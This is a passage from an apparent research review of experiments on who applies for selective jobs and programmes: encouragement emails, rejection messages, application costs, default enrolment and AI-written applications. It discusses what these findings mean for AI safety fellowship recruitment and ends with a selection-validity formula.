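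When the CV showed gender, women were less willing to apply than men with similar CVs, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Hiding gender reduced the difference by about a quarter, because women became more willing to apply and men's willingness did not change. Candidates with higher test scores more strongly preferred the blind process, so the extra applicants were not mainly weak ones. Women had good reason to prefer it, since recruiters who could see gender were less likely to hire a woman than a man with the same CV. But most of the gap remained, and hiding gender from a recruiter does not change how women judge their own performance. They guessed that they had answered about half a question fewer correctly than men with the same score did.

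Even the reduction of a quarter may not carry over to a real announcement. Each candidate considered both versions of the CV, which drew attention to the difference, while real applicants would see only one. When Boring and colleagues used only each person's first set of choices, they could not distinguish the effect of the blind process from zero, but that comparison had only a 13% chance of detecting the change in the gender gap that they had estimated from both sets.

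Boring and colleagues also found that a blind process can discourage rejected candidates from reapplying. They told every candidate, truthfully, that one recruiter had decided not to hire them. Women and older candidates were more reluctant to apply again if that recruiter had seen the blind version of their CV, because they could not attribute the rejection to prejudice. For a fellowship that rejects over 95% of applicants and hopes the best of them will return, this could cancel part of the initial gain.

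### More applicants or better ones

The clearer bar on Upwork seems to have drawn fewer applicants overall but more who were qualified. If the three groups of freelancers were equal in size, about 50 people applied for the expert job under the vague wording and about 40 under the invitation. The published percentages imply that about 13 of the 50 were qualified, compared with about 21 of the 40.

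| Change | All applications | Qualified applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation with a stated test score (Upwork) | Fell from about 50 to 40 | Rose from about 13 to 21 |
| Shorter list of requirements (Uber) | Rose by 7% | More highly skilled men, fewer highly skilled women |
| "Apply even if unsure", with skills taught on the job | Rose by almost 22% among minority women seeking internships | Not measured |
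| Equal-opportunity promise | No clear change | Fell from 48.5% to 43.6% of qualified job seekers |
| Chief executive's quotation | Rose from 61.3% to 74.8% of minority job seekers for the permanent job | Not measured |

The drop in unqualified applications on Upwork is better established than the rise in qualified ones. The invitation reduced the share of unqualified freelancers who applied for the expert job by 7 percentage points, a drop very unlikely to be due to chance. It raised the share among qualified men and women together by about 10 points, with a margin of error of about 12. This increase is more likely to be real given the larger Prolific experiment, where both qualified women and qualified men applied more often when they knew the required score. A programme whose reviewers have little time for each form would benefit from either fewer unqualified applications or more qualified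 ones.

The sentence that AI safety programmes use is more likely than a stated score to raise the total number of applications, because it gives people well below the bar as much reason to apply as people just above it. The sentence may still be useful, since a few excellent marginal applicants could justify many extra applications, but nobody has yet counted such applicants.

The experiments that did measure qualifications also used a much lower standard than a fellowship does. An advertisement that attracts more people from the top quarter, as on Upwork, may not attract more from the top twentieth. Uber's shorter lists put off highly skilled women, which suggests that the strongest candidates can respond differently from everyone else.

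## Field experiments with personal invitations and with rejected applicants

Besides advertising, a programme can write to particular people and invite them to apply. This takes more work per person but lets the programme choose whom to encourage. It can invite people who have never applied, if it can find them, and people it has previously rejected, whose addresses and scores it already has.

### Two emails from a society's president

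The experiment that most resembles recruiting for a technical fellowship took place in American political science. The Society for Political Methodology runs a competitive summer conference on applied statistics, where about 70 to 80 graduate students present their research each year. Applicants submit a proposal, preferably with a letter of support from a faculty member, and a committee of nine academics selects the participants.

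For the 2014 conference, Unkovic, Sen and Quinn (2016) collected the names and email addresses of 3,945 graduate students in the 50 top-ranked departments (*Does Encouragement Matter in Improving Gender Imbalances in Technical Fields?*). They randomly chose half to receive two emails from the society's president, who addressed each student by first name, described some benefits of attending and encouraged them to consider applying. The other half received no personal message, though some probably saw the general call for proposals.

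Of the students who received the emails, 95 (4.8%) applied, compared with 42 (2.1%) of the rest, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The president wrote to about 37 students for each extra application, partly because the list included everyone in those departments, even students of political philosophy with no interest in statistics. The emails raised women's application rate by 3.2 percentage points and men's by 2.3. Unkovic and colleagues estimate an 87% probability that the emails had a larger effect on women.

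Some of this increase may have come from students learning about the conference, rather than from less self-screening. In the ten best departments, applications roughly doubled, from 26 to 50. In departments ranked 26th to 50th, they rose from 4 to 22. Students in these lower-ranked departments may have been less likely to hear about the conference without the president's emails.

### How good were the extra applicants?

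The committee accepted 39 of the 95 invited applicants (41%) and 25 of the 42 others (60%). But the 41% mixes two kinds of people, those who applied because of the emails and those who would have applied anyway. Since chance decided who received the emails, about 42 of the invited students would have applied without them, and the committee would have accepted about 25 of those. Subtracting them leaves the marginal applicants:

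(39 − 25) / (95 − 42) = 14 / 53 ≈ 26%

The calculation assumes that the emails discouraged nobody from applying and did not change the proposals of people who would have applied anyway. The same subtraction works for smaller groups.

| Group | Invited: accepted / applied | Not invited: accepted / applied | Marginal applicants: accepted / applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 39 / 95 | 25 / 42 | 14 / 53 |
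| Men | 26 / 54 | 15 / 27 | 11 / 27 |
| Women | 13 / 41 | 10 / 15 | 3 / 26 |
| Departments ranked 1–10 | 24 / 50 | 14 / 26 | 10 / 24 |
| Departments ranked 11–25 | 9 / 23 | 9 / 12 | 0 / 11 |
| Departments ranked 26–50 | 6 / 22 | 2 / 4 | 4 / 18 |

Roughly one in four marginal applicants succeeded, less than half the rate among people who applied unprompted. The sample is small, so their true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 50%, and the difference between men and women could easily be due to chance. The best estimate still suggests that marginal applicants were weaker on average but included a fair number whom the committee wanted.

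The committee had a fixed number of places, so every marginal applicant it accepted displaced somebody else. In 2013 it accepted 79 of 114 applicants. In 2014 it accepted 72 of 161, including applicants from outside the experiment, so the 14 marginal applicants took about a fifth of the places. The committee evidently preferred them to the 14 people who would otherwise have presented, but nobody measured by how much or compared their talks.

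The conference accepted 45% of its applicants that year, so the success rate of one in four won't carry over to a much more selective fellowship.

### The missing letters

Of the 41 invited women who applied, 21 had no letter of support, compared with 4 of the 15 women who applied without an invitation. The conference did not require a letter, but the committee accepted only one of the 25 women who lacked one, compared with 22 of the 31 who had one.

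By subtraction, 17 of the 26 marginal women and 12 of the 27 marginal men had no letter. The emails produced no extra acceptances among men without letters, while about 11 of the 15 marginal men with letters got in.

The president's emails encouraged students to apply but gave no advice about letters or about what makes a good proposal. Unkovic and colleagues suggest that women had fewer mentors to ask, or were less confident about asking them. They also consider whether some students took a personal invitation as a sign that they would get in and so made less effort, though this doesn't explain why women were affected more than men. Short notice may also have mattered, since the second email went out only nine days before the deadline.

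The society could easily have mentioned letters in the emails, but this might not have saved all 17 applications. Faculty are presumably more willing to support a strong proposal, so a missing letter may indicate a weak one. Even among women with letters, the committee accepted 12 of the 20 invited applicants and 10 of the 11 others. That difference could be due to chance, but the women who applied only because they were invited could also have had proposals that were weaker or suited the conference less well. In a follow-up survey, invited women were more likely than uninvited women to work on comparative politics or international relations, and students in those two subfields accounted for 12 of the 15 rejections among invited women who answered. The invited women did not seem to be less trained, since nearly all the women who answered had taken at least five courses in quantitative methods.

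The emails may even have reduced the share of women at the conference. Unkovic and colleagues estimate that without the emails it would have accepted about 1.47 men for every woman, compared with the actual 1.67, though they call this weak evidence. AI safety fellowships could have the same problem, since people with no contacts in the field may need the most encouragement and are the least likely to have the insider references associated with success at MATS.

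### Asking staff to pass a vacancy on

An employer without a list of suitable people can ask its staff to suggest some. Nicks, Roy-Chowdhury and colleagues tested this at the British Ministry of Defence (*Increasing applications from women through targeted referrals*, 2021), in parts of the organisation where women made up less than half of applicants. Their trial covered 784 hiring managers and 1,052 civilian vacancies over five months in 2020. Half the managers received an email, signed by the HR director, asking them to challenge their team to share the vacancy with five women.

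Among applicants who said someone had referred them, women made up 55% for these managers' vacancies and 40% for the other managers'. But women's share of all applications did not rise (40.7% against 41.5%), because men applied more often too. Referrals were also rare, reported by only 229 of about 9,100 applicants in the email group.

The managers who received the email were also significantly more likely to find a suitable candidate, which is the more useful result for a programme with empty places. They made 290 hires for 503 vacancies, while the others made 251 hires for 549. It isn't clear why. Their vacancies drew about two more applications each, but only about 0.1 more referrals. Some applicants may have heard about the job from staff without mentioning it on the form. The managers may also have advertised more actively after a message from the HR director.

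AI safety employers who rely on trusted colleagues' recommendations could change whom those colleagues think of. Nicks and colleagues cite an experiment in Malawi in which men who were asked to refer people for a job referred other men 77% of the time. When the employer asked them for women, they referred about as many people as before, and the women they suggested were about as good as the men they would otherwise have suggested.

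### What rejection does to later applications

The conference emails led to about 39 extra rejections as well as 14 extra acceptances. If rejection discourages people, a programme that invites many hesitant applicants may lose some of them for good.

There is evidence that rejection discourages women more than men in fields where most workers are men. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Wharton study finds women less likely to continue STEM job search* (2025) describes a study by Tiantian Yang, Jiayi Bao and Ming Leung of 700,000 applications for more than 200,000 freelance jobs. After a rejection, women were less likely than men to keep looking for work in IT and programming. Yang told Knowledge at Wharton that limited opportunities and women's views of themselves both make it hard to stay in such fields. The records don't show whether the women who stopped were good enough to succeed later, or whether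 they found better work elsewhere.

London Business School describes a mathematical model in which women's lower rate of reapplying shrinks their share of the applicant pool in some settings but hardly matters in others. The long-run effect depends on how many people reapply. Suppose 30 women and 70 men apply for the first time each round, and everyone is rejected. If 20% of the women and 25% of the men reapply after each rejection, women's share of the pool settles at about 29%, barely below the 30% expected if nobody reapplied. If 41% of the women and 59.5% of the men reapply, it settles at about 23%.

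### Inviting near misses to try again

Those higher rates come from the New South Wales government in Australia, which tested whether it could persuade unsuccessful candidates for senior posts to apply again. Bohnet, Chai and colleagues, in *Closing the Gender Gap in Re-Applications for Senior Roles*, studied 553 women and 833 men who had reached the final round and been turned down, so there was little doubt that many of them were qualified.

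A third of the finalists heard nothing more after the rejection. The employer emailed another third within about a week to say that fewer than one in five applicants got as far as they had, that most people apply several times before they succeed at this level, and that it would like them to apply again. The last third received the same email and then a phone call from a recruiter, who pointed out current vacancies that might suit them. The recruiter also told women, but not men, that the organisation was committed to having more women in senior roles.

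| Applied for another senior role within six months | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| No further contact | 41.0% | 59.5% |
| Email | 45.4% | 50.9% |
| Email and phone call | 51.9% | 54.1% |

The email alone had no clear effect on women, while the email and call together raised their rate by about 11 percentage points. Men's rate fell in both groups, though only the drop after the email alone was statistically significant. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that men may have assumed everyone got the same email and expected fierce competition for the next post. Men who thought they were runners-up might also have been disappointed to learn they were only in the top fifth.

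If the three groups were about equal in size, roughly 20 more women and 15 fewer men applied again after the email and call, and 8 more women and 24 fewer men after the email alone. Both versions closed the gender gap, but neither clearly increased the number of experienced candidates who applied again. NSW Government's *Simple behavioural insights interventions significantly reduce the gender gap in recruitment* (2020), an earlier report on the same trial, also found no overall increase.

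Even the result for women is uncertain. Bohnet and colleagues report a p-value of 0.035 for the effect of the email and call, while NSW Government reports 0.097 for the same 27% increase. The two analyses presumably made different statistical choices, and a solid result should not depend on such choices. The call also combined personal attention, specific vacancies and a commitment to women, so the trial can't show which of these mattered.

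The New South Wales trial also shows that stated intentions can give a very misleading picture of how well such messages work. In a survey two weeks after the messages, 49% of finalists who had heard nothing said they intended to reapply, compared with 68% of those who had received the email and 76% of those who had also received a call. But only 29% of the finalists answered the survey, and those who had enjoyed the attention may have been more likely to respond, or more willing to give a favorable answer in return.

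MATS has reason to want people like these finalists to reapply, since its returning applicants do much better than first-timers. Nobody followed the Australian finalists long enough to report whether those who reapplied because of the call got the jobs.

### Giving a reason for the rejection

A cheaper option is to change the rejection message. Bapna, Benson and Funk (2021), in *Rejection Communication and Women's Job-Search Persistence*, tested three versions at a company in India that supplies temporary workers, mostly for sales, customer support and office jobs. Over 26 weeks in 2020, the company texted each rejected candidate one version, chosen at random. One said the successful candidates were "closer matches for the position", another said they were "better qualified", and the third gave no reason. All three invited the candidate to apply for other jobs.

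| Applied again within two months | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| "Closer matches" | 10.8% | 12.0% |
| "Better qualified" | 6.7% | 12.5% |
| No reason | 7.3% | 12.9% |

Women who read that other applicants had been a closer match were more likely to reapply, while men reapplied at about the same rate whichever message they received. With about 480 women in each group, the difference was about 18 women. It was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.024), but a repeat experiment could easily find a smaller effect.

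To find out why, Bapna and colleagues showed the messages to 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They tended to find "better qualified" demeaning, "closer matches" polite, and the message without a reason vague and impersonal. This would explain why the "better qualified" message discourages people, but not why it discourages only women. Bapna, Benson and colleagues acknowledge in their slides about the study, *Rejection Communication and Women's Job Search Persistence*, that men and women judged the messages in the same way.

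The company assigned the reasons at random, so they were unrelated to why each candidate had failed. A fellowship could not honestly tell every rejected applicant that others were a closer match, and doing so could keep weak applicants trying for years. Accurate reasons would be more useful, since they could encourage people who came close to reapply and spare the others the effort. The experiment did not test accurate reasons, and Bapna and colleagues had no data on whether the women who reapplied were eventually hired.

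### Do prompts reach people who expect to fail?

None of these experiments measured how confident people were before someone encouraged them, so the extra applicants might have been capable people who doubted themselves or fairly confident people who needed a reminder. Crépon, Frot and Gaillac come closer to distinguishing the two groups in *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (August 2026). They worked with the French public employment service and 52,465 unemployed people who answered a survey about their job search.

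Using earlier surveys and employment records, the researchers trained an algorithm to predict how far a person's expectations were above or below their real prospects. It sorted about a third of the participants into a pessimistic group and the rest into an optimistic one. The pessimists put their chance of finding a job within three months at 16% on average, and about 19% found one. The optimists put theirs at 59%, and 31% found one. As a group, the pessimists underestimated their chances only slightly, and their prospects were worse than the optimists'.

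Some participants in each group then received a short recommendation to consider four occupations close to the one they were looking for. Among people who had recently applied for jobs through the service's website, the recommendation raised optimists' applications to advertised vacancies by 11%, from an average of 4.3 to 4.8 over two months. Pessimists' applications rose by about 3%, which could easily be due to chance.

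This is a reason to doubt that prompting will bring in underconfident people. Even among optimists, the increase came from those who already thought they had a reasonable chance in other occupations. They sent about one more application each, while those who saw little chance outside their usual occupation sent no more than before. The recommendation also left people's beliefs about their chances mostly unchanged. It seems to have reminded people of options they already considered realistic, and people who have ruled themselves out of a fellowship don't see it as one of those options.

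However, the evidence is too weak to show that pessimists ignore prompts. The difference between the two groups' responses could be due to chance (p = 0.40), and the margin of error for pessimists includes an 11% increase. Pessimists also sent about 90% more applications directly to firms that had not advertised a vacancy, though this was an increase from only 0.26 per person to about 0.50. They were slightly more likely to have a job a year later, but the optimists were not, despite their extra applications.

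Among job seekers who received no recommendation, pessimists sent slightly more applications than optimists did, but they spent less time searching and were willing to accept lower pay. They seem to have aimed low because their expectations were low, much like the qualified women on Upwork who applied for the easier job. The experiment included only people who said they were actively looking, so it left out those who had given up altogether.

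Crépon and colleagues sent the pessimists a different message, which told them that searching works, that half of job seekers spend at least ten hours a week on it, and that they could aim for better-paid jobs. Those whose pay demands were below the median for their occupation and region also saw a specific wage to aim for. Recipients searched for almost an hour more per week, and the lowest wage they would accept rose by 1.9%. They did not send more applications, but those with low pay demands applied for better-paid jobs. After a year, about 41% of the pessimists who received no message had found work, and the share was 2.2 percentage points higher among those who received one.

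Their beliefs about the job market barely changed. The researchers think people responded to learning what others like them do and aim for, because the effects appeared mainly among people whose own figures were below the ones they saw. A fellowship could similarly describe the backgrounds of people it has admitted, though the French message was about searching for any job rather than entering one very selective programme.

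### Encouragement after people have entered

Encouragement could also improve the work of people who have already decided to take part. Graff Zivin and Lyons (2019), in *Increasing STEM undergraduate participation in innovative activities*, tested this in a contest for computer science and engineering students at the University of California, San Diego. Entrants had about three months to design an app that helps people fall asleep, and the first prize was $5,000.

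The university promoted the contest for two months, and 103 students signed up. The researchers then randomly chose 1,000 students who had not signed up and offered them $100 each to join, and 87 did. The paid entrants had slightly lower grades and less relevant majors than the volunteers, but 8.1% of them submitted a project, compared with 9.6% of the volunteers. Paid entrants with above-median grades did about as well as volunteers with similar grades, while those with lower grades did worse. A programme that paid people to apply would therefore do best to make the offer to people with some evidence of ability.

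Half the entrants, chosen at random, also received four encouraging emails during the contest. Of those, 7.4% submitted a project, compared with 10.4% of the others. The emails had no detectable effect on average, and they did not help the students who had joined for the $100 any more than they helped the volunteers. If a lack of confidence had kept those students from volunteering, encouragement should have helped them more. But the margin of error on the difference in submissions is about 8 percentage points, so the emails could still have had a useful effect.

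The emails appeared to help students with low grades and harm those with high grades, but only 17 students submitted anything, so a few projects could have produced that pattern. Students who received the emails were about 30 percentage points more likely to say they had not submitted because they ran out of time. Graff Zivin and Lyons suspect that the messages meant to build confidence mainly reminded good students how much work the contest would take.

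## Experiments that make applying cheaper

Encouraging people to apply does not reduce the time and effort it takes. A programme can also shorten the form, pay people for their time or take the first step for them. Whether this attracts good candidates depends on who was being put off by the time and effort.

### What a cost keeps out

When applying takes a lot of time or money, people who know they are unsuitable may not apply, which saves the employer from reading their applications. But it may also deter capable people who are unsure of themselves, short of money or busy. The economist Stefano Caria described both possibilities in a World Bank post about an experiment in Ethiopia, where applicants often have to visit a firm several times to hand in papers, take tests and attend interviews.

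Suppose a fellowship is worth £5,000 more to someone than their alternative, and applying costs them £250. By the earlier formula, they should apply if they think their chance of getting in is at least 5%. If the programme cuts the cost to £50, the break-even chance drops to 1%, and the new applicants are people who put their chance between 1% and 5%. If they are right, more than 95% of them will be rejected, and the higher cost was saving both sides time by deterring them. If many of them underestimate their chances, some will be as good as the people who applied before.

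The same form is also a bigger burden for some people than for others. A parent with a full-time job might value the burden at £500 and not apply despite a 9% chance of success, while a student who values it at £100 applies with a 3% chance. Here the burden keeps out the better candidate, and reducing it for everyone improves the pool. The success rate of marginal applicants, those who apply only because the form is easier, is therefore a fair test of the two views. If the burden mainly keeps out weaker candidates, marginal applicants should do clearly worse than those who would have applied anyway.

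For the burden of applying to sort people by suitability, they must also know something about how suitable they are. In *Recruitment and Selection in Organizations*, Alonso models job seekers who have only a rough idea of how well they fit a job. More accurate information can discourage some of them from applying and so make hiring more expensive, so an employer may prefer applicants who know less about their fit.

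### A phone call that starts the application

Job Talash, a job-matching service in Lahore, Pakistan, texts people about vacancies that suit their education, experience and preferred occupations. To apply, they phone the service, which sends the employer a standard CV. Vyborny, Garlick and colleagues (2024), in *Why Don't Jobseekers Search More?*, studied about 9,800 users over four years. The service also phoned a random half of them after each text, read out the same details and asked whether they wanted to apply. The callers followed a script and were told not to encourage anyone.

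The calls raised the share of vacancies people applied for, among those they heard about, from 0.2% to 1.5%, and the share of people who ever applied for anything from 21% to 44%. Employers offered interviews for 6.3% of the applications people made without a call and 5.9% of those they made only because of a call, with a plausible range of 4.9% to 6.9% for the second figure. At the political science conference, by contrast, marginal applicants succeeded less than half as often as the others.

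The call removed very little expense or work, so Vyborny and colleagues ran smaller experiments to find out why it worked. A text reminding people that they could ask for a free call back had a hundredth of the call's effect, letting people choose a time for the call had a quarter, and a second text listing the same vacancies had a fourteenth. The calls also didn't change how many offers people expected to get. They conclude that the main obstacle was the psychological difficulty of starting an application, which could come from inattention, procrastination or fear of rejection. They could not separate these causes, and only fear of rejection resembles self-screening.

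They explain the high interview rate by supposing that the difficulty of applying varies over time. Someone with a sick child may ignore an excellent vacancy one month and apply for a mediocre one the next, so a call in the bad month prompts a good application they would otherwise not have made. Additional applications are not always as good as the existing ones. When the service randomly moved a vacancy to the top of the list, more people applied, but only 2.4% of the extra applications led to interviews.

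Job Talash had already checked that everyone met the employer's minimum education and experience requirements, which does not happen in an open call for fellows. The calls also took a lot of work. The service phoned about 25 people for each extra application, even though each person heard about roughly three vacancies at a time. It is also unclear whether more people found work. A later survey, which fewer than half of the users answered, found a 1 percentage point increase in employment, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

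### Paying people to apply

In *The Selection of Talent*, Abebe, Caria and Ortiz-Ospina (2021) paid some people to apply for a clerical job in Addis Ababa. According to J-PAL's *Attracting Talented Workers by Reducing Application Costs in Ethiopia*, 4,689 people phoned to ask about the job, which paid $74 a month. The researchers offered a third of the callers $4.50 for completing the required testing session, told another third that the job paid twice as much, and told the rest only the ordinary terms.

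On the ordinary terms, 41% of callers applied. The $4.50 payment raised this by 11.5 percentage points and the doubled wage by 18.7. Both also raised applicants' average score on tests of cognitive ability. Caria reports that the payment doubled the number of applicants who scored as high as the top tenth of the ordinary group. So for every 100 callers, the ordinary terms drew 41 applicants, about 4 of them top scorers, and the payment drew 52 or 53, about 8 of them top scorers. If the payment put nobody off, about 4 of the 11 or 12 extra applicants were top scorers, or roughly one in three, compared with one in ten of those who would have applied anyway.

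Useful sorting would produce the opposite result. Caria estimates that applying cost people up to 13% of the monthly wage on average, or about $10, mostly in transport and lost earnings, and that up to 30% of callers on the other terms could not afford it. The improvement came from women, unemployed people and people with little experience. Abebe and colleagues find that more able job seekers faced higher costs and attribute this to "dynamic selection", in which able people who can easily afford to apply find jobs and stop looking, so the able people still looking are mostly those who find applying hard.

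Something similar could happen in AI safety if the able people with free time and savings have already entered the field. But most people considering a fellowship can spare an hour or two to fill in a form, so a small payment would probably do less. The Ethiopian employer could also tell who was good, because it paid people to sit a test and interviewed the highest scorers. An employer who paid for written forms would attract more applications but learn less about the applicants.

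Feld, Ip and colleagues (2023), in *Do Financial Incentives Encourage Women to Apply for a Tech Job?*, invited every eligible applicant for a tech job to take an online skills test and offered some of them up to $10 for finishing it. The offer had no significant effect on women or men. The Ethiopian payment was worth 6% of a month's wage, whereas $10 is very little next to a tech salary. Everyone invited had also already applied, so the result doesn't cover people who never start an application.

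### Entering people by default

Applying takes the least effort when people are entered by default. He, Kang and Lacetera (2021), in *Opt-out choice framing attenuates gender differences in the decision to compete*, had 482 Canadian students add up numbers for 50 cents per correct answer. The students could instead compete in groups of four, where the best earned $2 per correct answer and the others earned nothing. When students had to tick a box to compete, 47% of women and 72% of men competed. When they were entered by default and had to tick a box to leave, 75% of women and 76% of men competed. A repeat with 639 people gave nearly the same result.

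He and colleagues then hired 477 freelancers on Upwork to enter data and let them compete for a better-paid task. Making competition the default raised the share of women who competed from 57.3% to 66.7%, while men's share barely changed (72.5% and 71.6%). The gap between women and men was no longer statistically significant, but only 173 of the freelancers were women. If half the women saw each version, the margin of error on their increase is about 14 percentage points, so the Upwork result would be weak evidence without the two laboratory studies.

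It is also doubtful that the extra women on Upwork gained from competing. The ordinary task paid $5 plus 25 cents per correct entry, and the better one paid $7.50 plus $1 per correct entry. Only the top quarter of performers could win the better task, and anyone who competed and lost got no further work. Someone with a 25% chance of winning could expect about $1.88 plus 25 cents per correct entry from competing, roughly $3 less than from the ordinary task. Losers did save the time the last task would have taken. Even so, men may have been competing too often, and the default may have brought women closer to the men's rate.

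The default also weakened some of the sorting by performance. Without it, women who had completed few entries in a trial round were less likely to compete than men with the same output. Under the default, low output no longer deterred women. That helps if women take a poor trial too seriously, but it could also bring in people who had correctly judged their chances to be poor. The earlier paper *Leaning In or Not Leaning Out?* (He, Kang and Lacetera, 2019) at least found that people deciding whom to hire did not penalise candidates who had entered by default.

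### Information and guarantees in college admissions

In *Expanding College Opportunities for High-Achieving, Low Income Students*, Hoxby and Turner (2013) tested a $6 mailing that gave able students from poor families information about colleges and applications. According to Youth Today, recipients applied to 19% more colleges and were 78% more likely to be admitted to a top university.

The College Board, which runs the SAT, then tried a similar campaign on a much larger scale. *A national-level informational experiment to promote enrollment in selective colleges* (Gurantz, Howell and colleagues, 2020) describes the results for about 785,000 low- and middle-income students who scored in the top half on the SAT or its practice version. Some received a brochure with a personal list of 12 colleges, comparisons of likely costs and graduation rates, and application checklists. Others received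 only emails. Some brochure recipients could also apply to about 150 selective colleges without a fee, or send their test scores for free.

None of this changed where students went. The estimated effect on attending a four-year college was 0.0 percentage points, and the margin of error rules out an increase of more than 0.4. The typical SAT score at the colleges they attended rose by 0.3 points, from an average of 1,229. An earlier version of the study, *Realizing Your College Potential?* (Gurantz, Howell and colleagues, 2019), reported a gain in college quality for African-American and Hispanic students, but of only 0.02 standard deviations. Part of the difference from Hoxby and Turner's results may be that the College Board wrote to a broader range of students, with close to 500,000 in the email group. But it also posted brochures to most of its high scorers and to more than 100,000 students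 outside the top tenth. I expect a programme that copied the mailing today would get a result closer to the College Board's than to Hoxby and Turner's.

Students did use the free applications and score reports, so they probably applied to more colleges. But an extra application leads to enrollment only if the college admits the student and offers enough financial aid, and the campaign changed neither admissions decisions nor aid.

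*Closing the Gap*, by Dynarski, Libassi and colleagues, reports an experiment in Michigan that tested the effect of promising high-achieving students from low-income families free tuition at the state's leading public university before they applied. On average, the students would have qualified for the same aid anyway, but they would normally have found out only after admission. With the promise, 68% applied and 27% enrolled, compared with 26% and 12% without it.

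By the same subtraction as for the conference emails, 15 of every 42 marginal applicants enrolled, or about 36%, compared with 46% of those who applied without the promise. The true figure for marginal applicants is lower if the promise also led some students who would have applied anyway to accept a place. Marginal applicants may have been a little less likely to enrol, but the university gained far more students than it would have from a slight increase in interest.

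A student who already knew what aid to expect and cared only about the average result would have had little reason to respond to the promise. The large response must have come from students who expected less aid, disliked not knowing the price, or gave up when the process was complicated. For them, the value of getting in (A₁) depended on a price they would not learn until much later. A brochure could list what similar students usually paid, but students still had to apply to learn their own price, whereas the promise guaranteed it in advance. Some students may also have taken a personal offer as a sign that the university wanted them, which would have raised P.

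Gurantz and colleagues point to a similar pattern in other experiments, where information had larger effects when it came with personal help or a change to the process itself, such as a clear offer of full tuition. An AI safety fellowship that already publishes its stipend has removed most of the uncertainty about A₁. Its applicants are mainly uncertain about P, and a programme can't promise a place to everyone who hesitates.

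### When software writes the application

Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, almost anyone has been able to produce a tailored application in seconds. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) compared applications for small coding jobs on Freelancer.com before and after ChatGPT's release.

| | January 2021 to November 2022 | December 2022 to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs advertised | 33,112 | 27,500 |
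| Applications per job | 28.9 | 62.7 |
| People who applied | 92,048 | 134,431 |
| Applications per person | 10.4 | 12.8 |
| Share of applications from people the site's employers had never hired | 12.5% | 20.7% |
| Chance of success per application (earlier period = 100) | 100 | 45 |

Other things also changed between the two periods, so language models may not account for all of the increase. Freelancer.com added its own writing tool in April 2023, and people used it for 14% of the later applications, but nobody knows how many used ChatGPT instead. Applications have also risen outside freelancing. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) mentions that in 2025 LinkedIn reported 45% more applications than a year earlier.

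Applicants used to be sorted by how much effort they put into writing, as well as by whether they applied. More able freelancers tended to tailor their proposals more closely to the job. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a freelancer's chance of being hired as much as lowering their price by $26, for jobs worth $30 to $250. Afterwards, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether the person they hired would complete the job.

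Galdin and Silbert used the earlier data to simulate a market in which proposals carry no information about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This is an extreme case, but it is still a warning for programmes that select mainly on written answers, because in the model the profiles and ratings that employers could see explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

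Cui and colleagues studied the launch of Freelancer.com's writing tool, using more than 5 million applications for web development and marketing jobs. The tool gave the most help to people who had previously written generic cover letters, which made letters more alike. The correlation between a tailored letter and an employer's reply fell by 52%, with a larger drop among experienced employers. Employers gave more weight to reputation scores, which depend on past work on the site, and the correlation between those scores and replies rose by 22%. Total hiring did not change.

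Help with writing doesn't always make hiring worse. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) describes a 2021 experiment, run before ChatGPT's release, that offered spelling, grammar and style suggestions to a random half of 480,948 people joining an online labour market. Those who got the suggestions were 8% more likely to find work, and their employers were just as satisfied. The tool corrected what people had written about themselves, so it may have made their ability easier to see, whereas a program that writes the whole letter can hide whether the applicant has read the advertisement.

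Recruiters may ignore the parts of an application that software improves. *Labor market signals* (2026), a paper due to appear in the Journal of Labor Economics, reports that language models improved weaker applicants' letters the most but did not lead to more interviews, because the gains were in standard passages that recruiters gave little weight. It also found that recruiters valued good human-written letters more once they knew that some applicants used the models.

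### Hesitant people or more applications from the same people?

Making applications easier to write seems mainly to have increased applications from people who were already applying. Galdin and Silbert's figures imply about 766,000 more applications in the later period, and about 69% of the increase came from people who had been hired on the site before. If each person counts as either experienced or never hired, experienced freelancers went from sending about 32 applications each to about 62.

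Applications from newcomers, people without a previous job on the site, also rose, roughly tripling from about 120,000 to 357,000. Some of these people might not have applied if they had had to write every proposal themselves. But others may not have been hesitant at all, and may have been applying for years without success. Nobody measured how confident they were. In the 2021 experiment, newcomers who got help with their profiles sent no more applications than those who didn't, so weak writing does not seem to have held them back.

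Making it easier for everyone to apply can also make applying less worthwhile. On Freelancer.com, the average time between opening an advertisement and applying fell by about a quarter, from 1.47 to 1.08 minutes, while the chance of success fell by more than half. Applicants therefore won about 40% fewer jobs per minute spent applying, though this was partly because more applicants were newcomers. The Ethiopian payment went to callers for one job, and most of the competition for the Pakistani vacancies came from outside Job Talash, so neither experiment could produce this effect on the same scale.

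Freelancer.com members still have to choose where to apply, because free members can send only six applications a month and those on the cheapest plan that includes the writing tool can send 100. AI safety programmes have no shared limit on applications. Some AI safety recruiters already complain of CVs too closely tailored to be genuine. They could respond as employers on Freelancer.com did, by relying more on reputation. In AI safety, that would mean relying more on references from insiders, which outsiders tend to lack.

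## What missing applicants cost: a calculation

When qualified people do not apply, a programme chooses from a smaller pool, and the people it selects are a little worse on average. Nobody has measured this loss in AI safety, but a standard formula from personnel selection research gives a rough estimate.

Suppose that merit, meaning how well each applicant would do if selected, is normally distributed, so most applicants are near the average and few are far above it. The programme scores everyone and takes the highest scorers. Their average merit, in standard deviations above the average applicant, is

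r × φ(z) / p

Here p is the share of applicants the programme selects, and z is the cutoff score that only this share exceeds. φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and dividing it by p gives the average score of the people selected. The selection validity, r, is the fraction of their lead in score that is also a lead in merit. It is below 1 because some high scores are luck, and if it is 0, selecting by score is no better than choosing at random.

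Nobody has a good estimate of r for a safety fellowship. MATS could explain some of the variation in mentors' ratings from application data. The shares it explained correspond to correlations of 0.28, 0.58 and 0.51, but small samples and range restriction distort all three. The calculations below therefore use r = 0.5, and the result is then recalculated for 0.3 and 0.7.

### A large fellowship and a single post

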